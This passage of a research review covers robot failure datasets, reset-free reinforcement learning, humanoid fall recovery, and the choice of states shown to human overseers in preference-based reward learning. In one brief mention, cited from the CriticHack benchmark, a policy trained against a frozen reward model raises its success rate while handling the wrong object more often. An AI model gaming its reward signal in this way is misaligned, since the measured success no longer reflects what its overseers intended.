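Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, addressed the shortage directly by running a general-purpose robot policy in two simulators and keeping everything it did. The result is 124,354 trajectories on 85 tasks, of which 85,969 are failures. For 29,500 of them, on 50 tasks, the dataset also describes each failure event. There are 36 types of failure, such as a slipping grasp, and 15 outcomes, such as an object that isn't in its container. Each event also gets one of three recovery labels:

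- The robot restored what had gone wrong.
- It tried to and did not succeed.
- The problem was still there at a later check.

These labels record what one policy did and don't show what was possible. The label is the same whether a robot never picked up a dropped block because the robot was stuck or because the block was out of reach.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict progress, final success and all of these labels from up to eight video frames. Its F1 was 0.94 for both failure types and the actions that failed, and 0.97 for outcomes, but only 0.76 for recovery. Only 62% of the test trajectories had a known recovery label. Recovery is also harder to judge because it requires relating a failure to what happened afterwards.

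Gemini 3.8 Flash drafted the labels, and people checked and corrected some of them. On a sample, its labels for failure type and outcome agreed with a human reference 82% of the time. The high F1 scores therefore partly measure how well one model predicts another's labels.

Zhao and colleagues report that their model's error in estimating progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.34 for Robometer. The comparison is uneven because they split the data by trajectory, so their model was tested on the same 50 tasks it was trained on, in the same simulator and with the same policy. The other models had no such training.

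The effect on policy training is more informative. The reward at each evaluation was

change in predicted progress + predicted success (at the end only) − penalties for predicted failures.

The penalties are small. One type of failure costs at most 0.025, once per episode, and all types together at most 0.10, while completing the task earns up to 1 for progress and 1 for success. These are the average success rates on five simulated tasks, with 100 test scenes each:

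| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, simulator's own success signal | 40.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

A gain of 10 points from such small penalties is surprising. Two tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a stapler, account for about four fifths of the improvement over the simulator's signal, and the researchers list only one random seed for policy training, so some of the improvement may be luck.

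This reward doesn't use the recovery predictions. A robot that lets a bottle slip receives the same penalty for the slip whether or not it then picks the bottle up. It still has a reason to recover, because the progress score subtracts credit for steps that a failure has undone and restores it when the robot repeats them. But the experiment measured success on the whole task, so it doesn't show how often robots recovered.

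A smaller experiment on real robot arms tested recovery more directly. Operators took over after the policy had missed a grasp, dropped an object or placed it badly, and completed the task from there. Training on these corrections gave a success rate 7 percentage points higher than training on the same amount of ordinary demonstrations, but with only 100 trials per policy, the difference could be chance.

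### Failures unlike those in training

More data on failures clearly helps a reward model judge similar failures, but it is less clear that it helps with others. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a vision-language model on 52,598 episodes to judge whether a robot had succeeded. On new recordings of a robot from the training data, the average of the model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. On 459 episodes from laboratories and robots outside that data, this average barely changed, going from 79.4% to 78.2%. The model's confidence also became less reliable on those episodes.

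In a comparable test in RoboFailAtlas, a model trained on 10 tasks had an average progress error of 0.12 on those tasks and 0.18 on all 50. This implies an error of about 0.19 on the 40 unfamiliar tasks, if every task counts equally. A model trained on the same number of trajectories, spread over all 50 tasks, had an error of about 0.12 on those 40. The unfamiliar tasks shared a simulator and a policy with the training data, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how well the 10-task model recognised failures or recoveries.

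These tests hold out tasks, laboratories and robots, but not kinds of failure. When a cup slips from a gripper in a new laboratory, the model has still seen that kind of failure in training. To test unfamiliar failures, researchers would have to remove every example of one kind, such as slips, from the training data and then check how the model scores it.

The general-purpose models in RRM-Bench-1K offer indirect evidence, because they were not built as robot reward models. They predicted setbacks after drops and failed releases 10 to 36 percentage points more often than they did overall. After an object went to the wrong place, the difference was at most 4 points. A drop is visibly a mishap, but placing an object in the wrong basket looks like success unless one checks the instruction. Robometer, which trains on mismatched instructions, predicted setbacks after wrong placements 19 points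 more often than it did overall, so training on artificial failures may help models detect this kind of error.

Broad pretraining therefore seems to make up for some of the missing comparisons. GPT-6.1 Sol had a higher F1 on setbacks than any specialised single-camera model. But it recognises visible accidents better than less obvious mistakes, and a policy in training can drift towards behaviour the reward model doesn't penalise. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an example from CriticHack, another 2026 benchmark, in which training against a frozen reward model raised a policy's success rate but also made the policy handle the wrong object more often.

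## What learning without resets shows about coverage and recovery

In reset-free learning, nobody resets the environment between attempts. If a robot arm knocks a cup into a corner, the next attempt starts with the cup there. These experiments show how often agents end up in failed states and whether practice there teaches them to recover. Whether the findings apply to agents trained on human comparisons depends mostly on the reward, which a program supplied in almost all of these experiments.

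### How an agent practises without resets

In ordinary training, the agent returns to a starting state every 100 to 1,000 steps. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative in which the agent receives a starting state once and then continues from wherever it is. To cover the cases in between, the paper uses random resets. At each step, the agent is sent to a fresh starting state with probability ε, and otherwise the world responds to its action as usual. The average wait between resets is then 1/ε steps. Sharma, Xu and colleagues think a person could reasonably step in to reset a real robot every few hours to every few days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

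When a robot learning to close a door succeeds, someone must open the door before the robot can practise again. Researchers have found several ways to let the robot set up its next attempt itself.

The simplest approach is to train a *forward* policy and a *backward* policy that take turns. The forward policy tries to close the door, and the backward policy then earns reward for returning it to its open starting position. *Leave no Trace* works this way, and also checks for states that the backward policy may be unable to undo. The same idea extends to sets of tasks that undo each other. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) cites a robot hand that trained on such a set for more than 60 hours without a human reset.

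R3L, a method from 2020, replaces the backward policy with a controller that is rewarded for reaching states the robot has rarely visited. The forward policy then starts from wherever the controller stopped, so it practises from many different positions instead of one.

VaPRL uses a curriculum of starting states. The robot first practises from states close to the goal, such as a door that is almost shut, where its estimated chance of success is high. As this estimate rises, the starting point moves back towards the task's normal starting state. The robot has to reach each starting state itself, and the method relies on demonstrations for candidate states.

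Recent systems leave more of the planning to pretrained models. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a vision-language model directs the practice and favours tasks that the robot has recently done badly.

### Performance as resets become rarer

Sharma and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm with the time between resets increased from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. They used two simulated tasks, making a cheetah run and making a fish swim to a target. The learned policy got much worse in both, but for different reasons.

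The cheetah's problem came from how the algorithm estimates the value of each state. Each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, which depends on the one after that. In long runs this chain becomes very long, and learning becomes unstable. Cutting the chain was enough to fix the problem. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers made the algorithm ignore everything later, without moving the cheetah.

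The same change did not help the fish. A cheetah on an endless plain can improve its stride wherever it is, but a fish that has reached its target must leave before it can practise reaching it again. So researchers have to rule out a fault in the learning algorithm before they attribute poor results without resets to an agent getting stuck in bad states.

Sharma and colleagues also published a benchmark, EARL, with six tasks for simulated robots. In three of them, the reward is 1 when the goal is reached and 0 otherwise, and the agent gets a few demonstrations. A gripper has to move a mug to marked places on a table, and a robot arm has to close a door or insert a peg. Apart from the last row, the agents in this table got a reset only every 100,000 steps or more. The scores are averages over five runs, and 1 is perfect:

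| Training | Mug on table | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Controller that seeks new states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum of starting states | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reset-free methods did very well with the mug and mostly well with the door, but none of them learned to insert the peg. To find out why, the researchers compared where agents spent their time when trained with frequent resets and when trained with forward and backward policies. Without frequent resets, the gripper drifted towards the corners of the table and the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to enter. In another task, a four-legged robot in a pen wandered far from the places it was supposed to visit.

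They argue that resets keep an agent near the starting state and the goal, where it has a reasonable chance of earning reward. An agent that drifts away rarely earns any, so it has little to learn from. The maps of visited states fit this explanation, but they don't prove that drifting caused the failures, because the gripper also drifted and still learned its task.

The drifting may have helped the gripper. In another test on the mug task, the researchers started the finished policies from states drawn uniformly instead of the usual ones. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, the one trained with a backward partner lost 14.3%, and the one trained with a curriculum lost 2%. Given their scores in the table, the three policies would then score about 0.50, 0.81 and 0.96.

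This is good evidence that practice from varied states makes a policy more robust, but it comes from a single easy task. A mug in an unusual place on a table is also hardly a failure, since the gripper can still reach it and pick it up. The test requires a competent policy from reset-free training, and there was none for the peg task.

Besides drifting, an agent can miss useful practice by staying where it already earns reward. The standard algorithm with rare resets collected the most reward *during* training on two of the six tasks. Such an agent gets no reward for leaving the goal and trying again, so it does best by staying there.

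### Scenes that the robot cannot repair

A door is always within the robot's reach, so a backward policy can in principle undo whatever the forward policy did, but a cup that falls on the floor may be out of reach. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark in which this happens regularly.

They worked with two pretrained policies, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Both had learned from large collections of demonstrations, and the researchers trained them further by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Each of the four scenes has two objects and two places to put them, such as a plate. The robot has 80 steps to carry out an instruction of the form "put the [object] on the [receptacle]", and then gets the next instruction in the same scene, with everything left where it ended up.

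OpenVLA and SpatialVLA both reached a success rate of 65% when the scene was reset before every task. With a reset after every four tasks, OpenVLA reached 37% and SpatialVLA 25%. With a reset only after every 32 tasks, OpenVLA's success rate was 0% and SpatialVLA's was 2%.

Part of the problem was the arm's starting pose. The demonstrations normally start with the arm in a fixed pose, but without resets the arm starts each task wherever it finished the last one. Moving the arm back to that pose between tasks, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every four tasks and by 10 points with resets every 32.

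Telrandhe and Sharma had the same problem with a robot arm they had built themselves. Their policy for placing a cube in a tray worked the first time they ran it alone. In a continuous loop with a second policy that took the cube out again, it failed five times out of five, until they made the arm return to its home pose between attempts. None of the policy's demonstrations had started from poses like the ones in those five attempts, though nothing was broken or out of reach. If a policy's training data is narrow, starting from an ordinary position can be as bad as starting from a failed one.

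(Conversely, many real failures do no lasting damage. In later sessions with the same arm, an attempt to place the cube directly after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as the 28 out of 47 for all attempts. An earlier session had ended less well. The gripper twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it, and the program in charge would have gone on ordering the same attempt indefinitely.)

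The objects were also part of the problem in CRONOS. Success peaked just after each reset, then declined as the objects spread out and eventually left the arm's reach. Once that happens, the robot can't get them back, so it earns no reward and has nothing to learn from until the next reset.

Wu and colleagues compared several remedies against a baseline of SpatialVLA with arm resets and a scene reset every 32 tasks, which reached 14% success. A script that checked the scene between tasks, and forced a reset if an object had fallen off the table or out of reach, raised success to 64%. Resetting often early in training and rarely later gave 40%.

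Learned resets didn't help. In one version, the robot alternated between its normal tasks and putting the object back on the table, much like a backward policy, and did as badly as the baseline. In another, the robot also practised moving objects to the other receptacle, to add variety, and failed to learn any task. Wu and colleagues point out that these extra tasks are as hard to learn as the original ones, and that the robot can knock things off the table while practising them too.

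The script gave the best results even when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets, so resetting the scene more often does not fully explain its success. However, it reads the objects' positions directly from the simulator, while a real robot would have to recognise an unrecoverable scene from its cameras.

Training with a moderate amount of mess helped the policies. Wu and colleagues compared policies trained with a reset after every task and after every four tasks, for the same number of steps. In scenes with overlapping objects, resetting less often raised SpatialVLA's success from 55% to 64% and OpenVLA's from 55% to 59%. In cluttered scenes, both gained about 4 points.

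The difference was larger when the robot did four tasks in a row. On the first task, both kinds of training gave similar results. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training with rarer resets and 26% after training with a reset every time. For SpatialVLA, the rates were 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, OpenVLA's success rate was nearly twice as high with rarer resets, and SpatialVLA's was three times as high. A policy that always starts from a tidy table during training never learns to deal with the mess left by its previous attempt.

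### Carrying on after a collision

Robots learning to drive around obstacles are usually reset as soon as they hit something. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot continue from the point of impact until it reached a fixed number of collisions. The robot earned 10 points for reaching its destination, lost 10 for each collision, and otherwise earned a small reward for getting closer.

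A budget of two collisions was enough to speed up learning. The robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer training steps than robots with immediate resets. Their final success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in one they had not seen. These are averages over ten runs.

A budget of 50 collisions, however, was worse than immediate resets throughout training, probably because a robot stuck against an obstacle can hit it dozens of times in almost the same way. Wang and colleagues tried a filter that ignored a collision if the robot's heading had changed by less than 3° since the previous one. In runs with this filter, collisions made up 0.4% of steps with a budget of two. With a budget of 50, they made up almost 10%, and the filter ignored 94% of them. The filter also made the choice of budget matter much less. Final success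 rates in the training environment varied by 3.0 percentage points across budgets, compared with 7.2 without the filter.

An agent can therefore spend more time in failed states without covering them well, because thousands of steps against one wall provide little information about other walls.

The study does not provide evidence about recovery. Its learning algorithm still treats every collision as an ending, with a fixed penalty of −10 to guard against termination bias and no rewards counted afterwards. It also discards the first collision-free step after each collision, which is the move that frees the robot. Wang and colleagues leave this step out deliberately because their tests count any collision as a failure, so what the robot does afterwards is irrelevant there.

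As a result, the training data contain failed attempts to free the robot from a wall but no successful ones. The robot instead gains more practice in difficult places, which it uses to avoid collisions.

### How humanoids learn to get up

Researchers who want a humanoid to recover from falls put the simulated robot on the floor rather than wait for the right failures to occur.

*ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts half of its simulated robots from random moments in recorded get-up movements, from lying flat to nearly upright. Lu and colleagues, whose G1 robot learned to get out from under furniture, initially start 20% of attempts in low positions, 40% in intermediate ones and 40% almost standing. Later they raise the share of low positions to 40%, and beneath obstacles every attempt starts low. The intermediate positions let the robot practise the end of the movement before it can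 get there from the floor. VaPRL's curriculum has the same purpose, but in these two studies the simulator can put the robot directly into each position.

In *HiFAR*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used just six starting positions, three face down and three face up, taken from hand-designed routines. During training, the reward for standing rose in four distinct steps, which they interpret as the robot learning to stand from one position after another. They made the task easier at first by restricting the robot to movement in a plane and loosening its joint limits.

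A robot that starts motionless on the floor doesn't learn what to do while it is still falling. Fu and colleagues therefore change the robot's speed abruptly every 15 to 20 seconds, by up to 5 metres per second. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) switch off the motors for up to a second, so the robot is already falling when its policy regains control.

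Training also has to drop the usual early termination rules, which end an episode when the body is too low or hits something. Xu, Li and colleagues explain that these rules make no sense for a robot that is supposed to hit the floor and get up again, so they end an episode only if the joints or the body move too fast. Lu and colleagues switch off early termination in the later stages of training so that the robot keeps practising after a failed attempt.

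With all this practice, the robots become very good at getting up. But practice isn't sufficient, as Fu and colleagues showed by changing the reward. Their basic reward for a fallen robot depends mainly on the height of its torso, with penalties for violent or wasteful movement. The full version adds a learned reward for moving naturally, which comes from a discriminator like GAIL's that compares the robot's movements with recorded examples. The table shows how often the robot got up from the floor, and how often it got up after a hard push and went back to walking or running as instructed:

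| Reward | Got up from the floor | Got up and carried on after a push |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 0% | 8% |
| With one discriminator for all movements | 95% | 92% |
| With separate scores for walking and getting up | 97% | 97% |

The robot with the basic reward failed in all 1,250 trials from the floor, although it followed walking commands more accurately than the others. Each row comes from a single training run, so another run with the basic reward might have found the movement by chance. Still, the result is consistent with the failure of single-stage training that He and colleagues reported.

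The experiment under obstacles supports the same conclusion. Without the reward for gradually making room, Lu and colleagues' robot usually stayed stuck under the plate that could only be lifted, even though it still earned rewards for getting completely clear and for standing. While stuck, it had no signal that it was on the right track. Removing the same reward lowered success only from 98.6% to 83.0% under plates that the robot could push aside, where almost any upward push makes some room.

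Help with exploration made less difference to the final result, at least with a good reward. Fu and colleagues pulled the fallen robot up by its head with a force of 400 newtons, about 63% of its weight, and reduced the force as the robot improved. With this help, the robot could do without the pull after about 1,900 rounds of training. Without the help, its success rate first passed 80% after about 16,900 rounds. The final success rates were 95.5% with help and 91.5% without, again from single runs.

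Skill at getting up also doesn't transfer to every kind of fall. Lu and colleagues tested the method of He and colleagues, which had been trained on open ground, in their own simulation. It succeeded in 97.6% of trials on flat ground but in only 34.4% beneath the plate that could only be lifted. Lu and colleagues' own policy, which had trained under single plates, succeeded in only 7 of 29 attempts when the real robot lay under a board and a ladder. The robot's arms slipped between the rungs and got caught, and nothing like that had happened in training.

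All of these robots could fall any number of times in a simulator. Falls are expensive on a physical robot, and many researchers would rather prevent them. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) let a separate recovery controller take over whenever a simulated robot leaves a region the designer considers safe. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced falls by a factor of 21 to 255, depending on the robot, with equal or better final performance.

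The drawback is that nobody sees what the robot's own policy would do outside the safe region. The policy learns to copy the recovery controller's successful recoveries, but it never tries its own. If people compared clips from this kind of training, they would be judging the controller in the states where the policy most needs feedback.

### Would it work with a reward learned from clips?

It is tempting to conclude that an agent trained on human feedback would also learn to recover if it practised without resets. That conclusion rests on three assumptions:

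1. Training without resets takes the agent into more failed states.
2. Practice in those states improves recovery if the reward there is right.
3. A reward learned from comparisons of clips is right there.

Solid evidence supports the claim that agents without resets visit more failed states. In CRONOS, the scenes got steadily worse between resets, and in EARL, agents drifted away from their goals. Visiting more failed states should also help the reward model. If the share of clips that show a failure rises from 2% to 20%, then in 700 random comparisons the expected number of pairs where both clips show a failure rises from 0.3 to 28.

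But those 28 pairs are only useful if they differ in ways that matter. Many of them might show the same robot against the same wall, or an arm moving above a table whose objects have all fallen off. People can't rank attempts at recovery in a scene where recovery is impossible.

More control over resets may be better for comparing clips than no control. The clips that Christiano and colleagues paired rarely began from the same state, but the simulators used for humanoids can place two robots in the same fallen position. A person could then watch two attempts to get up from the same fall, and the difference between the clips would be due to what the robots did.

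The claim about practice also holds up well, as long as its condition about the reward is met. Robots that practised extensively on the floor got up in 97% of trials with one reward and in none with another. The gains in EARL and CRONOS came from rewards that correctly registered success wherever the agent was.

We can't tell from these studies whether a reward learned from clips would be right in failed states. In EARL and CRONOS, a program with access to the simulation's state decides whether the task is done. The navigation robot's rewards are fixed numbers plus a measured distance. Chen, Wang and colleagues wrote a 14-term reward by hand. Sharma and colleagues say the reward could in principle be learned from data, but their benchmark doesn't test this.

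The motion rewards used for humanoids are an encouraging but partial exception. They are learned, and they work when the robot is on the floor, but they are learned from recordings of people getting up, so their data cover the positions that matter. The clips that people compare when giving feedback seldom show a robot getting up at all. Fu and colleagues also found that the quality of the recordings affects the results. When they used human movements only roughly adapted to the robot, in which parts of its body often sank into the ground, about 85% of attempts to get up succeeded after 20,000 rounds of training. With corrected movements, about 95% did.

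Without resets, a bad reward could also do more damage than usual. If every object has fallen off the table, a programmed reward is zero whatever the arm does, so the robot wastes time but learns nothing false. A reward model would give slightly different scores to different arm movements even though none of them helps, and the policy would train on these differences until the next reset, which in CRONOS could be more than 2,000 steps away. The same network also controls the arm when the objects are still on the table, so the bad habits might spread. This follows from how the training works, but nobody has tested it.

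Another difficulty is that the backward policy needs its own reward. A reward model trained on comparisons of how well a door was closed hasn't learned how to score opening it.

The closest thing to a direct test is GEAR, a system for robots that learn without resets, which Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) present in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. They note that a reward for such a robot has to "account for all eventualities", not just behaviour that begins in one starting state. They therefore use human comparisons for a more modest purpose.

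People see two states that the robot has visited and say which is closer to the goal. The system uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn a distance to the goal from their answers. To choose an intermediate target for the robot, it first discards any state that the robot has rarely or never reached from a position like its current one. It then picks from the remaining states, favouring those with a short distance to the goal. If none remain, the robot moves at random. Once the robot reaches the goal, it heads back to the start in the same way.

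The policy learns from hindsight rather than by trying to maximise a score. The system takes a stretch of behaviour, treats the state where it ended as if it had been the target, and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led there. This training is correct even if the people's answers were wrong. A mistake in the learned distance sends the robot to an unhelpful target and wastes time, but it doesn't teach the robot that a bad state is good.

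This worked on two real robots, each of which started with about ten demonstrations. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours, and a robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 comparisons from 22 people in one hour. In simulation, Balsells and colleagues also tested an earlier method that picks targets without checking whether the robot can reach them. The targets were often unreachable, and the robot got trapped.

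Those simulations also tested a more conventional method, which trains the policy directly on a reward learned from comparisons. It did worse than GEAR. This gives only limited support to the worry about learned rewards, because a program answered the comparisons and the two methods also differ in how the policy learns. Balsells and colleagues attribute GEAR's lead partly to better exploration and partly to its tolerance of an imperfect reward, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. It also measured success at the task, not recovery from failure.

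No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy without resets on a reward learned from human comparisons and then measures how well the policy recovers from failed states. The evidence that learned rewards go wrong in poorly covered states comes from other experiments, such as McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, and the evidence that practice in failed states helps comes from robots trained with other kinds of reward. GEAR's way around the problem wouldn't easily extend to a falling humanoid. Its check on which states are within reach relies on how often the robot has visited them, and Balsells and colleagues consider this valid only for a small set of systems that move slowly enough to stay close to balance.

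## Asking overseers about states the agent rarely visits

A person who compares 700 pairs of clips can't judge every state an agent might reach, so someone has to choose which states the clips show. Clips of the current policy make the reward model accurate in the states the agent visits most. Adding clips of rare states, such as a robot lying face down, teaches the reward model about situations that may matter later, but leaves fewer comparisons for the agent's current behaviour.

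### The case for current behaviour

Choosing pairs cleverly, for example by ensemble disagreement, often works hardly better than choosing them at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, blame questions about behaviour that has little to do with the current policy. They illustrate this with a robot that is trying to grasp blocks while its overseer tells it not to harm people. The advice is sound, but the robot still doesn't know how to grasp a block. (The example also shows a weakness of the argument, because a robot that works near people will need that advice sooner or later.)

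In the first experiment, a point had to learn to cross a square to the far corner from eight comparisons of five-step clips. Most of the clips PEBBLE picked showed places that the current policy rarely visited, whether it chose pairs at random or by disagreement. The point learned the task much better when the clips came from its recent behaviour.

Their method, QPA, is a small change to PEBBLE. PEBBLE draws its pairs from the last 100 episodes, while QPA draws them at random from the last 10 on most tasks. QPA also takes half of the policy's training data from those recent episodes, and it cuts each judged pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips. These are average returns over five runs, with a program answering the comparisons:

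| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The gain is more than four times its standard error on the walker, but less than one standard error on the quadruped, which has to get onto its feet before it can walk. Using recent clips alone, without QPA's other two changes, clearly improved PEBBLE on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

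Hu and colleagues also tested a compromise, drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole history of training and the rest from recent episodes, and performance fell. This is limited evidence for asking only about current behaviour, because a random draw from the whole history mostly brings back older attempts at the same task. The researchers did not choose clips to show failures that the finished policy would have to handle, and they measured average return from the usual starting states.

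The theory behind QPA has the same limitation. Hu and colleagues show that the average error in the estimated value of the current policy is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + α,

where ε is the reward model's average error over the states the policy visits and α is the error from estimating future rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and a robot spends one step in 1,000 on the floor. Getting every reward on the floor wrong by 1, the largest possible error, adds only 0.001 to ε and 0.1 to the bound. A perfect policy would be worth 100.

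Another reason for caution is that a simulated judge, which answers from the "true" reward, can be wrong about failed postures. On the cheetah task, it used only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah that was lying back but still moving forward above one that was standing still. People would usually choose the opposite. When the researchers answered 100 comparisons themselves, the cheetah moved more naturally, whereas the one trained on the simulated judge's answers sometimes rolled over.

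### Blind spots

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) object in *PB²* that QPA leaves "blind spots" in the reward model and can trap the agent. In one of their mazes, the first four comparisons led QPA's agent to the upper left, and it was still stuck there after 20 comparisons. All of its clips came from around that area, so the judge had nothing much better to choose.

The method trains three agents instead of one. An anchor agent maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them, as measured by a classifier that predicts which agent a state came from. An agent gets this bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's. With 20 comparisons, the method averaged 146 points in the maze, compared with 111 for QPA. Neither had learned much with eight comparisons. Replacing the bonus with a separate reward network for each agent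 gave results close to QPA's, because the networks soon became too similar.

The 90% rule keeps the agents useful but limits their variety to competent behaviour. A robot that spends much of its time on the floor would normally miss the threshold and lose its bonus. The method therefore helps people discover better ways of doing a task but is less likely to show them ways of recovering from a failure.

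### Questions about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, took a very different approach. Their method, ReQueST, asks people about behaviour that never happened:

1. An agent explores without human feedback, and a model of the environment learns from its experience to predict what follows each action.
2. An optimiser uses this model to invent informative behaviour. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and four neural networks learn to predict the labels.
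3. When the user is satisfied with the predictions, an agent uses the model to plan actions that maximise the learned reward.

The learned reward is a weighted average of three fixed numbers:

reward = p(good)·R(good) + p(neutral)·R(neutral) + p(unsafe)·R(unsafe).

In the navigation test below, the numbers were 1, 0 and −10, so even a 10% chance that a position is unsafe lowers its score by 1.

To invent a behaviour τ, the optimiser maximises

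J(τ) + λ·ln p(τ).

J(τ) measures how useful a label for τ would be, p(τ) is how likely τ is under the model, and λ controls how realistic τ has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn to find behaviour on which the four networks disagree, behaviour with high predicted reward, behaviour with low predicted reward, and novel behaviour, far from anything the user has labelled. The high-reward search is meant to expose states that the reward model wrongly scores as good, and the low-reward search adds unsafe states to the data.

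In the navigation test, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training but in the opposite corner when tested, with the trap in between. ReQueST classified all unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines collected labels only for what the agent did in the training environment, where it either followed the reward learned so far or moved at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

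The searches for high reward also exposed an extrapolation error. The initial demonstrations ran up and to the right, from neutral positions to good ones at the goal, so the reward model predicted that positions even further up and to the right would also be good. ReQueST proposed some of these positions, and the user labelled them neutral. This corrected the error, which persisted in the baselines.

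These results are less impressive than they look, partly because the users were simulated by a program that knew the true reward. Reddy and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check and deliberately built it to require questions about places the agent didn't visit in training. They also wrote the model of the agent's movement by hand for this task. Each question showed a single jump from the starting corner to anywhere in the square, although the agent could move only 0.01 of the square's width per step. The test therefore confirms that a reward model can learn about a trap if the user is asked about it, but not that a learned model of the environment would find the trap. Asking about random positions on the map also worked, but more slowly. When the test started in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse.

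The Car Racing experiment is closer to the problem of a fallen robot. The researchers trained its environment model on images, and training and testing used the same starting conditions. Questions constrained to be realistic worked best. Without that constraint, the invented clips were hard to understand even with a large λ, so the researchers started each clip from a real recorded state.

Leaving out questions with low predicted reward did more harm than leaving out any of the other three kinds. The car seldom left the road unless the system looked for ways to make it. This is the best evidence from ReQueST that some questions should be about rare failures, because nobody had designed this test around a change of starting state.

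The car experiment is weaker evidence about recovery. The low-reward clips showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, not finding its way back, and every step off the road was labeled "unsafe", whichever way the car was heading. The car still has an incentive to return if it can do so within the planner's 50 steps, because each new patch of road is worth 10 points. If returning takes longer, the reward doesn't guide it back.

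A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), tested ReQueST with real people in a 3D world where the agent had to collect objects. People spent 160 hours exploring safely to provide data for the environment model, and another 10 hours rating imagined behaviour. The resulting agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

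Safe exploration can make recovery harder to learn, because a model trained on few accidents can't reliably predict what happens after one. A person might then judge a way of getting up that real physics doesn't allow. A simulated robot avoids this problem because the simulator can compute what follows from any position.

### Exploring before anyone answers

Another way to get unusual positions into the clips is to let the agent seek out new states before feedback begins, as PEBBLE does. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which replaces the human judge with a vision-language model, also uses such a warm-up, partly because its experiments run in simulation. A physical robot exploring this way would probably fall in many new ways.

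The warm-up is usually short. Hu et al. and Driss et al. both use 9,000 steps, or nine episodes, on their locomotion tasks. In that time, an untrained robot can sprawl in many positions but probably can't get halfway up. With QPA, the clips from the warm-up also leave the pool of possible questions after about ten more episodes.

Exploration later in training usually aims at success. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the agent a bonus that depends on

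how common a state is in the preference data / how common it is in the agent's experience.

The aim is to reach states that people favour but the agent has rarely visited. A robot lying face down is unlikely to be in such a state. A kneeling robot might be, but only if people have already seen and preferred clips that include one.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a learned model to imagine behaviour, but its agent then carries out the most promising plan, and the judge sees clips of what actually happened. Plans score higher if their predicted reward is high or the models are uncertain about them, and the system selects pairs for comparison in a similar way. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, again with a simulated judge, the average success rate over the course of training was 76%. It fell to 69% without this way of selecting pairs, and to 63% with all the uncertainty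 bonuses turned off as well.

Like Yang and colleagues' method, these two favour promising states, so they would ask overseers about a fallen robot mainly if they wrongly rated the fall as promising.

### Giving every failure the lowest score

When questions are scarce, failures can be labelled without asking anyone. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) does this with a method named SDP. The method records 50,000 steps of a random policy, gives each step the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model to predict that reward. It also adds these steps to the agent's stored experience and lets the agent practise briefly before people make their first comparison. By then the agent's behaviour has changed, so people aren't asked about behaviour that already has a label.

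Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task and never made it significantly worse. SDP also beat PEBBLE in a study with 16 people, who answered 40 comparisons for swinging up a pendulum or 48 for balancing a pole on a cart. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed had included tests with anyone besides their own authors.

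Giving every fallen state the same label teaches a robot to avoid falling but not how to get up, because lying flat and pushing up onto its hands get the same number. The labels do give the scores an absolute level, though later training on comparisons may shift it.

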